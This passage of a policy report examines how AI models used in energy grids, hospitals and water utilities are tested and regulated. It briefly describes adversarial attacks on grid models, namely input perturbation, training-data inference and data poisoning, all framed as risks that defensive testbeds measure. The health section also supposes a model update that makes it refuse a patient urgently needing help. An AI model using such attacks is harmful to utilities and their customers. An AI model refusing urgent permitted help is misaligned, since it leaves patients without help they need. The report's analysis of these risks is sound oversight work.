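In addition to guidance, the energy sector has government-run facilities for testing AI models. The Department of Energy and Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory launched two of them in 2026, and these could produce measurements that the department's 2024 risk assessment lacked. Companies that run the bulk grid must also follow cybersecurity standards, but so far the standards and the test facilities are largely separate. A utility can comply fully with the standards without learning that its model is unreliable, and if it does learn this at a test facility, it has no duty to act on the result.

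### Mjölnir

On April 14, 2026, the department's Office of Cybersecurity, Energy Security, and Emergency Response (CESER) announced Mjölnir, a testbed for models that support energy operations, planning and grid management. Users upload a model and attack it (CESER, 2026). The results indicate how likely the model is to behave incorrectly, act unsafely or reveal sensitive data, and how it performs when something fails or an intruder gets in.

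Attackers could target a model that forecasts the next day's electricity demand. One who can alter its weather data might change each temperature reading by half a degree, too little for anyone to notice, and look for the combination of changes that moves the forecast most. If the forecast for a hot afternoon drops by 8%, the utility may schedule too little generation. Another attacker might send the model thousands of queries to infer what was in its training data, such as the electricity use of a particular factory.

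Mjölnir also lets users compare models and see how much more robust one is than another. This is useful because ordinary accuracy is a poor measure of resistance to attack. Two forecasting models could be equally accurate on last year's weather, while the attacks succeed 5% of the time against one and 30% against the other.

Such figures depend on the quality of the attacks used in testing. CAISI's tests of an AI agent showed that a model can resist known attacks fairly well and still be easy to fool with new ones. Even a model that resists every attack can make many mistakes when no one is attacking it.

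### Stormbreaker and configuration transfer

In July 2026 the department and the laboratory released Stormbreaker, which extends Mjölnir to language models and AI agents in power systems and operational technology. Language models are harder to test than forecasting models because their behavior depends on much more than the model itself. CESER (2026) lists six factors: the model, its instructions, the user's prompts, guidance on particular skills, the available tools and the environment. A conventional benchmark varies only the model.

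Products for control rooms can have many parts. Argonne National Laboratory has developed GridMind, an assistant for grid operators in which language models coordinate several specialized agents. One agent schedules power production, and another uses weather forecasts to simulate hurricanes and find where equipment could fail. Evaluators would learn little about whether the agents work well together from a score for the underlying language model.

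CESER calls the first of Stormbreaker's two methods configuration transfer. Testers change one or more components, keep the rest the same and measure the difference. CESER does not give a control-room example, but as an illustration with invented figures, testers of the alarm assistant could replay 200 storms with five critical alarms each and count how many of the 1,000 critical alarms the assistant ranks too low.

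| What the testers change | Critical alarms ranked too low |
|---|---|
| Nothing (the utility's usual setup) | 10 |
| A newer version of the model | 13 |
| Shorter instructions | 11 |
| No access to maintenance notes | 36 |
| A neighboring utility's grid and alarm codes | 85 |

The newer model may be no worse than the old one. If alarms were independent, two equally good setups would often differ by about five misses by chance. The gap of 26 for the maintenance notes is much too large to be chance, and it would probably remain meaningful after correcting for errors that cluster within a storm. The utility has learned to worry more about losing the notes than about the new model, and not to rely on a vendor's excellent results at a neighboring utility.

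Changing one component at a time can miss bad combinations. For example, the newer model might do well with the maintenance notes but terribly without them. With three options for each of five components, testing one change at a time takes 11 configurations (the usual setup and ten variations), while testing every combination takes 243 (3^5). A computer could replay the storms for all 243, but someone would have to build each configuration first.

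CESER's list of components includes users' prompts but not the users, so the utility would still need its own simulator to find out whether tired staff notice the assistant's mistakes.

### Limit discovery

In Stormbreaker's second method, limit discovery, testers make a scenario harder and harder until the model fails. For the alarm assistant, they might start with 50 alarms in ten minutes and keep doubling the number. Perhaps the assistant copes with 400, the number in the utility's worst storm so far, but starts to leave out the earliest alarms at 800. Its limit is then somewhere between 400 and 800, so the testers should try 500 and 600 next.

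The vendor could use the result to design the product. If the assistant is still reliable at 500 alarms but not at 600, the vendor could make the display return to the plain alarm list above 500. The vendor could not have found that limit from an average score over 200 ordinary storms.

More alarms make a storm harder to handle, and so do failed sensors, simultaneous faults and late readings. An assistant that handles 500 alarms with perfect data might fail at 150 with one dead sensor, so the utility needs a limit for each kind of difficulty and for the likely combinations.

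A single run at each step would be misleading. If the assistant failed 10% of the time at every step, it would still pass all five runs 59% of the time (0.9^5). By the formula used for the alarm trials, the testers need 29 runs without a failure at a step to be 95% confident that the failure rate there is below 10%.

A regulator would also have to choose a threshold for failure. CESER presents Stormbreaker's lack of "a single static threshold" as an advantage, and for research it is, because testers learn how a model fails as well as whether it does.

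### Who can use the testbeds

CESER intends both testbeds for utilities, grid operators, technology vendors, national laboratories and others. For Mjölnir, it also names AI providers and research institutions, and says that other organizations must be "qualified". Anyone interested in Stormbreaker can email the team behind AI-FORTS, CESER's program on AI and energy security. CESER's *Artificial Intelligence For Operationally Resilient Technologies and Systems* lists the program's three aims as defending energy systems against attacks that use AI, using AI for defense, and protecting the AI that energy companies rely on. The testbed announcements do not mention prices, waiting times or how CESER would choose between applicants. A rural cooperative with one technician may well be eligible but lack the time to prepare a test.

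Closed models are a particular problem for Mjölnir because users have to upload the model, and a utility that rents one doesn't have the file. The developer could upload it instead, but few developers would share such a valuable file to help a customer choose an alarm product. Mjölnir is therefore most useful for models that utilities and vendors train themselves and for models with downloadable weights.

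Stormbreaker's methods could work on a closed model, because testers can change the instructions and tools around the model, or give it harder scenarios, by sending queries to the developer's computers. CESER has not stated which models it accepts or on what terms. Testers might need the developer's permission, and they would have to be careful with real storm recordings, which can show how a utility's grid is laid out. Using a simulated grid would avoid sending that information to another company, but the results would be less specific to the utility.

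Neither testbed appears to have published results by early December 2026. CESER's announcements describe what the testbeds can do, but not how any model performed. Some confidentiality is reasonable, because a list of attacks that work against a utility's forecasting model would help an attacker. CESER could still publish how much performance typically changes when testers switch the tools or the grid, without naming the models. That would help utilities judge how far to trust a vendor's test results from another setting.

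The results are not binding, but a utility could give them some force through a contract. For example, it could require its vendor to repeat the storm tests in Stormbreaker before each update, provided CESER gives the vendor access.

### What CIP-010 requires

FERC describes NERC's mandatory cybersecurity standards, known as CIP (critical infrastructure protection), as results-based, meaning that they do not specify a technology and each company decides how best to comply. Using a language model in a control room therefore does not in itself violate the standards. That leaves the question of what the utility has to do when the model changes.

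The most relevant standard is NERC's *CIP-010-4*, on configuration changes. Its purpose is to "prevent and detect unauthorized changes" to the computer systems that run the bulk grid, so that nobody can compromise them and destabilize the grid. It covers systems that NERC classes as high or medium impact, which include the control systems at most large control centers. The main steps are:

1. The utility records each system's approved configuration, called the baseline. This lists the operating system or firmware, commercial and open-source software with version numbers, custom software, open network ports, and security patches.
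2. It authorizes and documents any change that departs from the baseline, and updates the record within 30 days.
3. Before the change, it works out which required security controls the change could affect. Afterwards it checks that they still work. For high-impact systems, it also has to test the change beforehand where this is technically feasible.
4. Before installing new software, it checks who supplied it and that nobody has tampered with it, if the supplier offers a way to do so.
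5. For high-impact systems, it looks for unauthorized changes at least every 35 days.

Auditors check the record against the equipment. NERC's *CIP Evidence Request Tool (ERT) v9.0 to v10.0 Change List* includes a request for the baseline "installed in production" on a particular date. If a utility lets a technician install unapproved software, it may have to explain the installation to an auditor a year later.

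### Model updates that the record misses

The baseline has no entry for an AI model, its weights or its instructions. Whether an update shows up in the record depends on how the vendor delivers it. The table assumes CIP-010 applies to the alarm assistant.

| Change | Effect on the baseline | Effect on the advice |
|---|---|---|
| The vendor installs a new version of the assistant on the utility's server | The version number changes, so the utility has to authorize it | Could be large |
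| The vendor replaces the model's weights on that server but keeps the product's version number | Unclear, because the utility might treat the weights as data | Could be large |
| The developer updates a model that runs on its own computers | None | Could be large |
| The vendor rewrites the assistant's instructions | Probably none | Could be large |
| The utility applies a security patch to the server's operating system | The list of patches changes, so the utility has to authorize it | Probably none |

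In the third case, the program on the utility's server does not change. Its version number, open ports and patches are the same as the day before, and it sends the same alarms to the same address, but the answers it gets back are different. An auditor who compared the server with its baseline would find no difference.

Even when the record changes, the utility does not have to test the assistant's advice. The checks in step 3 cover security controls, such as passwords, network access and protection against malware. The new version of the assistant could pass all of them and still put an overheating transformer at the bottom of the list. The check in step 4 would not catch this either, because it only confirms that the update is genuine, and a bad update from the real vendor would pass.

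NERC wrote the standard to keep intruders out, so faulting the standard for this would be unfair. Other NERC standards cover how utilities run the grid, including the operating limits they must stay within. If bad advice leads a utility to break one of those limits, NERC can penalize the utility whatever software it used. But that penalty comes afterward, and there is no check on advice equivalent to the security check that CIP-010 requires when software changes.

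### Which assistants the standard covers

The assistant in the table may not come under CIP-010. NERC's definitions cover a device if its failure or misuse would harm grid reliability within 15 minutes. A vendor could argue that an assistant that only gives advice cannot do this, since the control-room operator makes the decision. That argument is weak if ten minutes of inaction on a critical alarm can damage equipment.

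Whether CIP-010 applies also depends on where the server is. The standard covers what NERC calls protected cyber assets, which FERC (2025) defines as devices connected within the same security perimeter as a more important system. If the assistant runs on a server beside the main control system, it is probably covered even if its advice could not do harm within 15 minutes. If it runs on the utility's business network and receives only a copy of the alarms, it probably is not covered, even if the same employee reads its advice in the same room.

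Models that run on a developer's computers are still unusual in the most important control systems. Energy Central's blog post *What cloud risks does CIP need to address* argues that most cloud use in these systems is impossible today because high- and medium-impact systems must meet more than 100 requirements and parts of requirements, and cloud companies cannot supply evidence that they are met. The post describes low-impact control centers as one of the few places where utilities could use the cloud now, but CIP-010 does not apply to low-impact systems.

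Silent updates are therefore a limited problem at present. A utility will mostly run the model on its own equipment where CIP-010 applies, and the main danger there is an unrecorded change to the weights or instructions. CIP-010 usually doesn't require a baseline for systems where a utility can easily rent a model over the internet. Silent updates will become a bigger problem if NERC makes it easier to run important control systems in the cloud.

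A utility can close much of the gap without waiting for NERC. It can add the model's exact version, its instructions and its list of tools to the utility's own baseline, and run an automatic daily check for changes. If the model runs on the utility's own server, the utility can also store a digital fingerprint of the weights, which changes if anyone alters the file. For a rented model, it has to rely on the version number the developer reports and a daily test on old alarms.

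That longer baseline would be close to Stormbreaker's list of components. When a component changed, the utility could replay its storms with the old and new versions and authorize the change only if the results were good enough. NERC could require this by adding the model and its instructions to the baseline, and adding the quality of the advice to the checks that follow a change. The addition to the baseline would be easy to write, but for the quality check NERC would have to define "good enough", or at least require each utility to define it in advance.

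NERC (2026) is already revising CIP-010 and a related standard because FERC ordered changes to the rules on supply-chain risk in September 2025. Under the revisions, utilities would reassess suppliers' risks, document their decisions and extend protections to devices near important systems. Reassessing a supplier could include asking how it updates its models, but the project's stated scope is cybersecurity and does not include the reliability of a model's advice.

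### The white paper and the CIP Roadmap

NERC addressed AI directly in a 2024 white paper on AI and machine learning in real-time operations. The paper is advisory, so it may influence how control rooms use AI but does not require them to test it.

The plan NERC published in January 2026 could have led to such a duty. NERC's staff had to compare the CIP standards with emerging risks and recommend ways to fill the gaps. *CIP Roadmap* (Buchanan, 2026), a presentation by a NERC manager, gives AI as an example of those risks, along with cloud services and new types of companies on the grid.

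NERC's *Critical Infrastructure Protection Roadmap* (2026) ranks the targeting of AI tools 21st of 22 security risks. The lowest-ranked risk is "regulatory lag", the danger that slow rules discourage utilities from adopting better security technology. None of the roadmap's recommendations is about AI.

The ranking deserves some skepticism because NERC's method cannot easily distinguish a safe technology from a new one. NERC scored each risk from 1 to 5 on several criteria. AI received 3.33 for impact, more than electric vehicle chargers, which finished three places higher. AI ranked low mainly because its likelihood score was 2.25. One of the four criteria behind that score was historical precedent, and NERC's scale gives the lowest mark to a highly novel risk with no known precedent. Few utilities have let AI influence real-time operations for long, so there are few incidents to count.

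NERC also surveyed the industry, which ranked AI 18th among the risks. According to Buchanan, 43 of the 88 responses indicated fatigue with the number of risks, so the order near the bottom of the list is weak evidence. NERC advises treating the scores as rough categories rather than precise rankings.

The definition of the risk is also narrow. NERC considered attackers who poison the data an AI system learns from. In its example, a poisoned dataset causes an automatic voltage system to keep adjusting several transformers back and forth until some customers lose power. The scenario leaves out an update that accidentally makes a model worse, and a fault that misleads 50 control rooms during the same storm. The focus on attackers is understandable in a security plan, but no other part of the CIP program covers those failures.

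In an appendix, NERC matched risks to 16 types of control. It matched AI to only one, playbooks for responding to incidents. Configuration and change management, the subject of CIP-010, matched 14 other risks but not AI. A playbook is useful once staff know that the model has gone wrong, but a record of changes could help them find out why. Such a record could also help in NERC's own example of a voltage system that learned from poisoned data, because the system would normally receive a new version of the model before it misbehaved.

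Some of the Roadmap's general recommendations would still help. NERC wants guidance on how utilities can check suppliers' answers about security, and a utility could use the same approach to question an AI vendor. NERC also wants to study whether low-impact systems need more of the basic protections. Those protections would make AI in these systems harder to tamper with, but not more accurate.

### The proposed 100-series

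One of the Roadmap's recommendations could affect AI considerably. NERC made a project on cloud services a high priority, and the project has proposed a second set of CIP standards, the 100-series. Morgan Lewis' *Rethinking CIP Compliance for Cloud and Emerging Technologies* (2026) describes the series as a parallel, more flexible model for cloud and third-party environments.

NERC's drafting team first tried to fit cloud services into the existing standards. By August 2025 it had concluded that this would take too many changes, according to a presentation by WECC, one of NERC's regional bodies (*Project 2023-09 Risk Management for Third-party Cloud Services*, 2026). The team decided instead to write new standards that correspond to the old ones without repeating them. It explained the approach in a white paper in December 2025 and posted drafts of four standards for informal comment in July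 2026.

The main compliance document would be a security plan that explains how the utility protects a system and which duties belong to the cloud provider, according to *NERC's Proposed CIP-100 Series* (2026), an article by the training company HSI. Such a plan could suit a rented model better than a baseline, because the utility cannot list the software on a developer's computers but can write down who must do what. The plan for the alarm assistant might require the developer to announce each new version 30 days in advance, the vendor to keep the old version running, and the utility to replay its storms before switching.

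But NERC designed the series for cloud services, and it applies to AI only because so many models run in the cloud. A plan could assign every duty for passwords, backups and patches and leave out the model's version. Whether such a plan would comply depends on the final wording. If NERC does not require notice of model updates, the series could widen the gap in CIP-010 by letting important control systems use models that change on someone else's computers. The drafting team could prevent this by adding a sentence or two, which would be much easier now than after approval.

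None of the new standards was in force as of August 2026, when HSI's *NERC CIP 100 Series* (2026) expected formal comments and voting later in the year. FERC would then have to approve the standards, and utilities would need time to prepare. NERC's last big change of this type concerned virtualization, which lets one physical computer run as several separate ones and was already common in ordinary business computing when that project started. The timeline in the final draft of NERC's *CIP-010-5* (2024) begins in March 2016. FERC approved the resulting standards in March 2026, and they take effect on July 1, 2028, although ReliabilityFirst's *CMEP August 2026 Update Letter* (2026) notes that utilities may adopt them early. The cloud standards project started in 2023, so if it took as long, its standards would apply from about 2035.

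## Health: medical devices, clinical software and hospital purchasing

Health regulation depends on what a product is for, so three products built on the same language model can require three different tests in the same hospital. For example, an app might help patients with diabetes follow their insulin plans at home, while a tool in the hospital's record system suggests antibiotics to doctors. A third product might draft discharge summaries, which tell a patient's next doctor what happened in the hospital.

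| Product | Likely treatment under federal law | Who judges whether it is good enough |
|---|---|---|
| Insulin app | A medical device, because it gives patients treatment instructions | The FDA, before the vendor can sell it |
| Antibiotic adviser | Exempt from device review if doctors can check the basis for its advice | The vendor decides whether it is exempt, and the hospital judges its quality |
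| Discharge drafter | Record-keeping software, usually outside the FDA's reach | The hospital |

Suppose an update makes the model slightly worse at copying numbers. The app might record a blood glucose reading of 115 as 151. The adviser might misread a kidney function test and suggest too high a dose. The drafter might turn 10 units of insulin into 100. The drafter's error could be the most dangerous, because the next doctor may have no other record to compare it with. But only the app's vendor would have to consider whether the change needs the FDA's permission.

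### What the FDA accepts as evidence

Most AI devices reach the market through 510(k) clearance. The vendor must show that its product is "substantially equivalent" to one already on sale, meaning it has the same intended use and any technical differences raise no new questions about safety. New types of device with low or moderate risk go through another process, and the riskiest devices need full approval, usually with clinical trials.

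McGuireWoods' *A Pathway for Clinical AI Developers Opens* (2026) describes the FDA's clearance of UpDoc, an app much like the one in the example. UpDoc's maker announced the clearance on June 25, 2026, and calls the app the first medical device software with patient-facing language models. A doctor enters an insulin plan for a patient with type 2 diabetes, including the starting and maximum doses and the rules for adjusting the dose. The patient reports blood glucose, meals and symptoms by typing or talking, and the software calculates the next dose from the doctor's rules.

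The evidence was fairly modest. The FDA's *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary* compares UpDoc with an older insulin product, d-Nav, and marks clinical studies "not applicable". The FDA accepted studies in which patients and doctors showed that they could use the product safely, along with documents on the software's design, testing, hazards and cybersecurity. The summary mentions a "Conversation Service" but never a language model, and gives no error rate for the conversations. (The app's legal category is a calculator for predicting lung function, which suggests how far the FDA sometimes has to stretch its categories.)

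Clearing the app without a clinical trial was defensible because fixed rules, not the language model, choose the dose, within limits set by a doctor. But those rules protect the patient only if the numbers entered are right. If a language model recorded a spoken "115" as 151, the software would calculate the dose for the wrong reading. A vendor can reduce this risk by making the patient confirm each number on the screen, but then has to test whether patients check the number before tapping to confirm it.

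### Approving updates in advance

Normally a vendor has to file a new submission with the FDA before making a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. In December 2022 Congress provided an alternative, the predetermined change control plan. The vendor describes the changes it expects to make, how it will test each one, what result counts as a pass, and what new risks the changes could bring. If the FDA approves the plan along with the device, the vendor can make those changes later without a new submission. The FDA confirmed in its clearance letter to UpDoc that no new submission is needed as long as each change is consistent with the plan.

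UpDoc's plan covers six kinds of change:

- adjusting default values and clinical definitions, such as the target range for blood glucose
- updating the list of insulin products
- adding dosing features, such as corrections before meals
- improving the screens and adding languages such as Spanish
- accepting existing data from new sources, such as another glucose monitor
- supporting new ways to enter data, such as voice commands

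(The FDA's summary announces six categories but numbers only five, the last of which combines new data sources and new ways to enter data.)

UpDoc must pass all of its automated tests and keep the dosing logic deterministic with every change. Data from a new source must match manually entered values exactly. NIST's framework and the financial control objectives have no pass marks like these.

Tests that allow no errors suit a dosing formula much better than a conversation. A language model that handles 99.9% of conversations correctly would have only about a 61% chance of handling 500 without an error. The vendor would need to set an acceptable error rate instead, and the FDA would have to agree to it.

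### When another company updates the model

A change plan assumes the vendor knows what will change, can test it before patients use it, and can hold it back if it fails. A vendor that rents its model may be unable to do any of these. UpDoc's plan does not include replacing a language model, so a vendor with a similar plan would have to work out whether a new model required a new submission.

Developers also control aspects of a model besides its accuracy. Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026) lists refusals, content policies, answer format and version control among the things a third-party model may influence. For example, a developer might make its model more cautious about overdoses. The model might then refuse to answer a patient who had accidentally taken a double dose of insulin and needed to be told to call for help. The developer's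 own tests could count that refusal as an improvement.

Renting a fixed version solves much of the problem until the developer retires that version. A vendor could also write a plan that allows a new version if it does at least as well as the old one on several thousand recorded conversations, with a separate limit for dangerous errors. That would work for planned replacements, but not for changes the developer makes without notice.

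### Whether the FDA has authorized a generative AI device

A spokesperson for Health and Human Services told MedTech Dive after August 2026 that the FDA has authorized more than 1,500 devices with an AI component but none enabled by generative AI. This seems to conflict with UpDoc's announcement in June. Perhaps the FDA counts a device as enabled by generative AI only if the generative model performs the medical function, which in UpDoc's case is calculating the dose. The agency could clear this up by stating in its public summaries whether a device contains a language model.

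Other products come close to the line:

- In September 2026, Hall (2026), in *Foundation Model-Based Chest X-Ray AI Software Gets FDA Nod*, reported the clearance of software that finds abnormalities in chest X-rays. It derives from a foundation model, meaning a large model that developers adapt to many tasks, but it detects and locates abnormalities rather than writing text.
- In November, a company announced that its software for drafting radiology reports had received a breakthrough designation (*Harrison.ai Receives FDA Breakthrough Device Designation*, 2026). This gives a company more contact with the FDA and faster review, but not permission to sell.
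- A pilot program called TEMPO lets some companies collect data from real use without prior authorization. One participant, Limbic, provides cognitive behavioral therapy through phone calls with an AI voice agent.

Many companies avoid the question of FDA regulation by selling administrative tools. Suzanne Levy Friedman, a lawyer, told MedTech Dive that most generative AI tools on the market are "dancing around the FDA-regulated space" and that nobody wants to be the guinea pig. If she is right, unclear device rules have pushed companies toward products that nobody outside the hospital has to check, such as the discharge drafter.

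### The August 2026 discussion paper

The FDA has taken advice on generative AI since at least 2024, when its Digital Health Advisory Committee held its first meeting to discuss how to oversee generative AI devices throughout their life. The committee met again in 2025 to discuss digital mental health devices. Experts there worried about people turning to unregulated chatbots for support, and one warned that some commercial chatbots falsely claim to be therapists.

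On August 18, 2026, the FDA published *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, a discussion paper with 26 questions, and took comments until October 19. The paper is neither draft nor final guidance, and it does not address whether the agency would need new legal powers.

*Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026) proposes judging risk by how independently the software acts and how much harm a wrong output could do. It lists four levels of independence: giving information, directing someone to act, acting under a professional's supervision, and acting alone. A product can move between levels during one conversation. For example, a chatbot might begin by explaining what chest pain can mean and end by telling the patient to stay at home.

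The FDA is considering an approach to evidence before sale that is loosely based on how doctors qualify. The vendor would first run benchmarks on medical knowledge, safety and communication, then confirm the results in a clinical setting. One option is "shadow deployment", in which the device runs alongside normal care without affecting it. For example, a hospital could run the insulin app on a month of patients' messages while nurses continued to answer them, then compare the two sets of answers. This would be a system-level test because the FDA would evaluate the finished device, not the underlying model alone.

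Lenz points out that the paper doesn't explain how vendors should derive the criteria for passing. She is right that this question should arguably come before the choice of test, because a month of shadow deployment produces an error rate, but someone still has to decide whether that rate is low enough.

The FDA also asks whether it could accept more uncertainty before sale in return for closer monitoring afterward. This makes sense for rare errors, because a trial with 1,000 conversations would probably miss a dangerous mistake that occurs once in 10,000. But monitoring works only if someone notices and counts the mistakes. Lenz writes that the FDA has been reluctant to make this trade in the past, although its guidance allows it for some devices.

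The FDA asks how vendors should detect and evaluate updates to third-party models. It also suggests a voluntary "master file", in which a developer would give the FDA confidential information about its model, according to Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026). Device vendors could refer to the file in their applications. In MedTech Dive, the lawyer Brigid Bondoc compared this to a maker of gel capsules for drugs showing its recipe to the FDA but not to its customers.

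Master files could give a health regulator information that it otherwise has little power to demand from developers. A capsule's recipe may stay the same for years, but a file on a language model would soon be out of date unless the developer had to report each update. Hospitals also would not see the file.

The paper drew more than 500 comments, according to RAPS's *GenAI*. *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that groups representing doctors and hospitals want technology companies to be responsible for the safety and performance of these devices because, they say, the makers are best equipped to evaluate them. These groups have an obvious interest in someone else being liable, but they are right about tests of the product itself, which a vendor can do once for all its customers. But only the hospital can find out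 whether its own nurses overlook a device's warnings.

### Decision support that escapes review

The antibiotic adviser may need no FDA review at all. In 2016 Congress exempted decision-support software that meets four criteria, which Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) and Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) discuss. In simplified form, the software must:

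1. not analyze medical images, or signals from diagnostic tests and monitors
2. display or analyze medical information, such as a patient's records or a treatment guideline
3. support or advise a health professional, not a patient
4. let the professional "independently review the basis" for its advice, so that they do not mainly rely on it

The insulin app fails the third criterion because it advises patients. For a language model that advises doctors, the fourth is the hardest to meet. Nobody can trace its advice through the model's billions of numbers, and the reasons it gives may not be what produced the answer. A doctor can still check the advice if the model cites the guideline and test results it used. Checking these citations can expose an invented guideline but is less likely to reveal an omission. If the model misses a penicillin allergy on page 40 of the record, its citations may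 all be correct and the doctor may not notice the error.

The FDA revised its guidance on these criteria on January 6, 2026. It will now ease enforcement for some software that recommends a single diagnosis or treatment to a doctor, according to National Law Review's *Ringing in the New Year with Digital Health* (2026). The 2022 version favored software that offered several options, which could have encouraged vendors to add a second, worse antibiotic just to avoid review. The new policy removes this incentive, but a single recommendation is easier to accept without thinking.

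Easing enforcement does not change the law, so such software may still be a device, and the FDA could change its policy again. The agency revised the guidance without asking for public comment, which Gonzalez and Newberger (2026), in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, call unusual for changes of this size. They note that the guidance doesn't specifically mention AI, even though the FDA's commissioner presented it as promoting AI innovation. Vendors of language models therefore have to apply the fourth criterion largely on their own.

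### Model cards in health records

A hospital that buys exempt software needs another source of evidence. A rule from the Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), part of Health and Human Services, provided one. ONC certifies electronic record systems. Certification is voluntary for vendors, but hospitals need a certified system to avoid cuts in Medicare payments, so nearly all of them use one.

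In January 2024, ONC (2024) published new certification requirements for decision-support tools. A vendor that supplied a predictive tool as part of its certified system had to give users access to information about the tool, including its purpose, training data, measured performance, and update plans. ONC later called this information a "model card".

The rule set no minimum performance and did not necessarily cover tools that hospitals bought separately. It might also not have covered the discharge drafter, since it concerned tools that support decisions. Still, before using a tool on children, a hospital could learn from a card that the vendor had tested it only on adults.

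ONC then proposed removing the model-card requirements as part of HTI-5, which would drop 34 of 60 certification criteria and revise seven (ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability*). It cited a lack of demonstrated clinical usefulness and the White House's policy of deregulating AI, according to Reed Smith's *HTI-5 proposal signals health IT deregulation and FHIR-first interoperability*. The cards may lack clinical usefulness for doctors, who have little time to read one during an appointment, but that reason is less convincing for the people who choose a hospital's software, because they can read the card once before signing a contract.

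HTI-5 is now a final rule, which ONC's *HTI-5 Final Rule* describes as removing and revising requirements to reduce developers' costs. In early December 2026, it was unclear whether the final version had dropped the model cards entirely. A hospital can protect itself by requiring the model cards' disclosures in its contracts.

### Guidance for hospitals

The Joint Commission, a nonprofit that accredits most US hospitals, published guidance on using AI responsibly in September 2025. It wrote the guidance with the Coalition for Health AI, a group that includes health systems and technology companies. Its seven elements are governance, privacy and transparency, data security, quality monitoring, confidential reporting of safety incidents, assessment of risk and bias, and staff training.

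The guidance is voluntary, and a hospital doesn't lose its accreditation for ignoring it. It could gain force over time, because the Joint Commission's inspectors visit hospitals regularly and Medicare accepts the commission's accreditation in place of a government inspection. The two organizations planned detailed playbooks and a voluntary certification. Like the financial control objectives, the guidance sets no limit on errors, so a hospital could follow it and still use a poor product.

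The Health Sector Coordinating Council, which represents the industry to the government, has concentrated on cybersecurity. In November 2025 it previewed AI guidance planned for release in 2026, on subjects including governance, medical devices and outside suppliers. The guidance could help a hospital ask how a vendor protects patients' data, but it would be less useful for finding out how often the tool that drafts discharge documents leaves out an allergy.

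### How many hospitals test AI themselves

A 2021 study by Andrew Wong and colleagues at the University of Michigan shows why hospitals should test products on their own patients. They examined a model from the records company Epic, used by hundreds of hospitals, that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. They compared its alerts with patient outcomes in 38,455 hospital stays. The model missed 67% of the patients who developed sepsis, even though it raised alerts for 18% of all hospitalized patients, and it performed substantially worse than Epic had reported. It was not a language model, and Epic has since revised it.

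The best national figures come from an American Hospital Association survey. Paige Nong and colleagues analyzed the 2023 answers of 2,425 hospitals in *Health Affairs* in January 2025. They found that 65% used predictive models. Of those hospitals, 79% got models from the company that supplied their record system, 61% had tested models for accuracy on their own data, and 44% had tested them for bias. About 40% of all hospitals therefore both used predictive models and had checked their accuracy locally.

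These figures probably overstate how much useful testing takes place. Hospitals described their own practices, and a hospital could answer yes after a brief check of one model. The survey also mostly predates the spread of language models in hospitals. Testing a discharge summary written by a language model takes more work than testing a sepsis prediction, because a clinician has to read the whole record to see what the summary left out.

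Hospitals were more likely to test models locally if they belonged to a larger health system, had high operating margins or built their own. Independent hospitals with little money are the least able to run these tests. Kellie Owens, a medical ethicist at New York University, told MedTech Dive that academic medical centers examine AI tools closely, but that vendors don't always make sure their products keep working well.

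Small hospitals also have too few patients to test a model's discharge summaries quickly. To rule out a serious error rate of 1 in 100, clinicians would need to check 299 summaries and find no serious errors, the same number the bank needed for its closed alerts. At ten minutes each, this takes about 50 hours. A health system that discharges 200 patients a day has enough summaries by the second day, but a rural hospital that discharges two a day needs five months, and by then the developer may have updated the model.

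## Water: small utilities and borrowed guidance

Most water utilities have far fewer staff than even a rural hospital, and nobody has written AI guidance for them comparable to the banks' control objectives. The Safe Drinking Water Act applies to nearly 144,000 public water systems, according to the Congressional Research Service's *July 2026 Water System Cyber Incidents*. About 49,500 of these are community systems, which serve the same residents all year and supply more than 324 million people. The rest include schools and campgrounds with their own wells. The EPA classes 81% of community systems as small, serving 3,300 people or fewer. Together, these roughly 40,000 utilities serve 7% of community system customers, an average of fewer than 600 people each.

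The policy site Legis1 reports that fewer than 10% of community water systems serve 10,000 people or more, but that these systems supply 84% of customers. Guidance that only large utilities could follow would therefore protect most people's water. It would do little for the smaller utilities, which make up more than 90% of the total and have the fewest staff to run tests.

In May 2026 GAO told Congress that the water sector struggles with old equipment and too few workers, according to WaterISAC's *GAO Report* (2026). At a small utility, the person who sets the chlorine dose may also read the meters and repair burst pipes.

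Cybersecurity is often poor too. In the summer of 2026, hackers attacked hundreds of water systems in at least 12 states. Many of the affected devices had default passwords or none and should never have been connected to the internet, according to *Cyber experts call on CISA to create mandatory federal OT rules* (Greig, 2026). Some utilities issued boil-water notices and switched to manual operation (Lyngaas, 2026, *Sweeping cyberattack on water systems in multiple states has officials on edge*). A utility that hasn't changed a default password is unlikely to keep a record of model versions. The utilities that switched to manual operation still had staff who could run the plant by hand, a skill those staff could lose if they came to rely on AI.

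### How utilities use AI

The evidence on AI use is thin and mostly concerns large utilities. *Adoption of Artificial Intelligence in Drinking Water Operations*, published in 2023, surveyed a random sample of 49 large US utilities. Twelve of them (24%) had used some form of AI, mainly in experiments or partial models. Because the sample was small, the true share could plausibly have been between about 15% and 38%. According to Xylem, which sells water technology, Bluefield Research documented 107 utility-led AI projects worldwide in 2025.

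Water utilities seem to use language models mainly for office work. The Water Research Foundation's *Evaluating Scalability, Reproducibility, and Impact of GenAI and Agentic AI* (2026), a call for research proposals, mentions chatbots that search regulations and help with customer service. It describes utilities as "just beginning" to pilot AI agents. The foundation also found little information on whether a pilot at one utility would work at another. This gap matters most to small utilities because they rarely run their own pilots.

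### What the EPA and the water associations have published

Neither the EPA nor any US water association appears to have published a minimum standard for AI that advises on drinking-water treatment. So far, the EPA has addressed narrower subjects or referred utilities to general guidance.

At an EPA briefing in February 2026, NIST's Martin Stanley warned utilities about manipulated inputs and bad operational decisions, then directed them to the AI Risk Management Framework, according to Water Online's *EPA Threat Briefing Highlights Expanding Cyber, Physical, And AI Risks*. A utility with two employees would find 72 subcategories in the framework but no numerical thresholds. Stanley also coauthored the outline of NIST's planned infrastructure profile, which may eventually be more useful to small utilities.

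The EPA has also warned utilities about AI companies that file public records requests for operating data. One company asked for every 2026 log from a utility's SCADA system, the software that monitors and controls its pumps and tanks. The EPA advised utilities to consider how sensitive the data are before responding, because combined logs from many utilities could reveal weaknesses across the sector.

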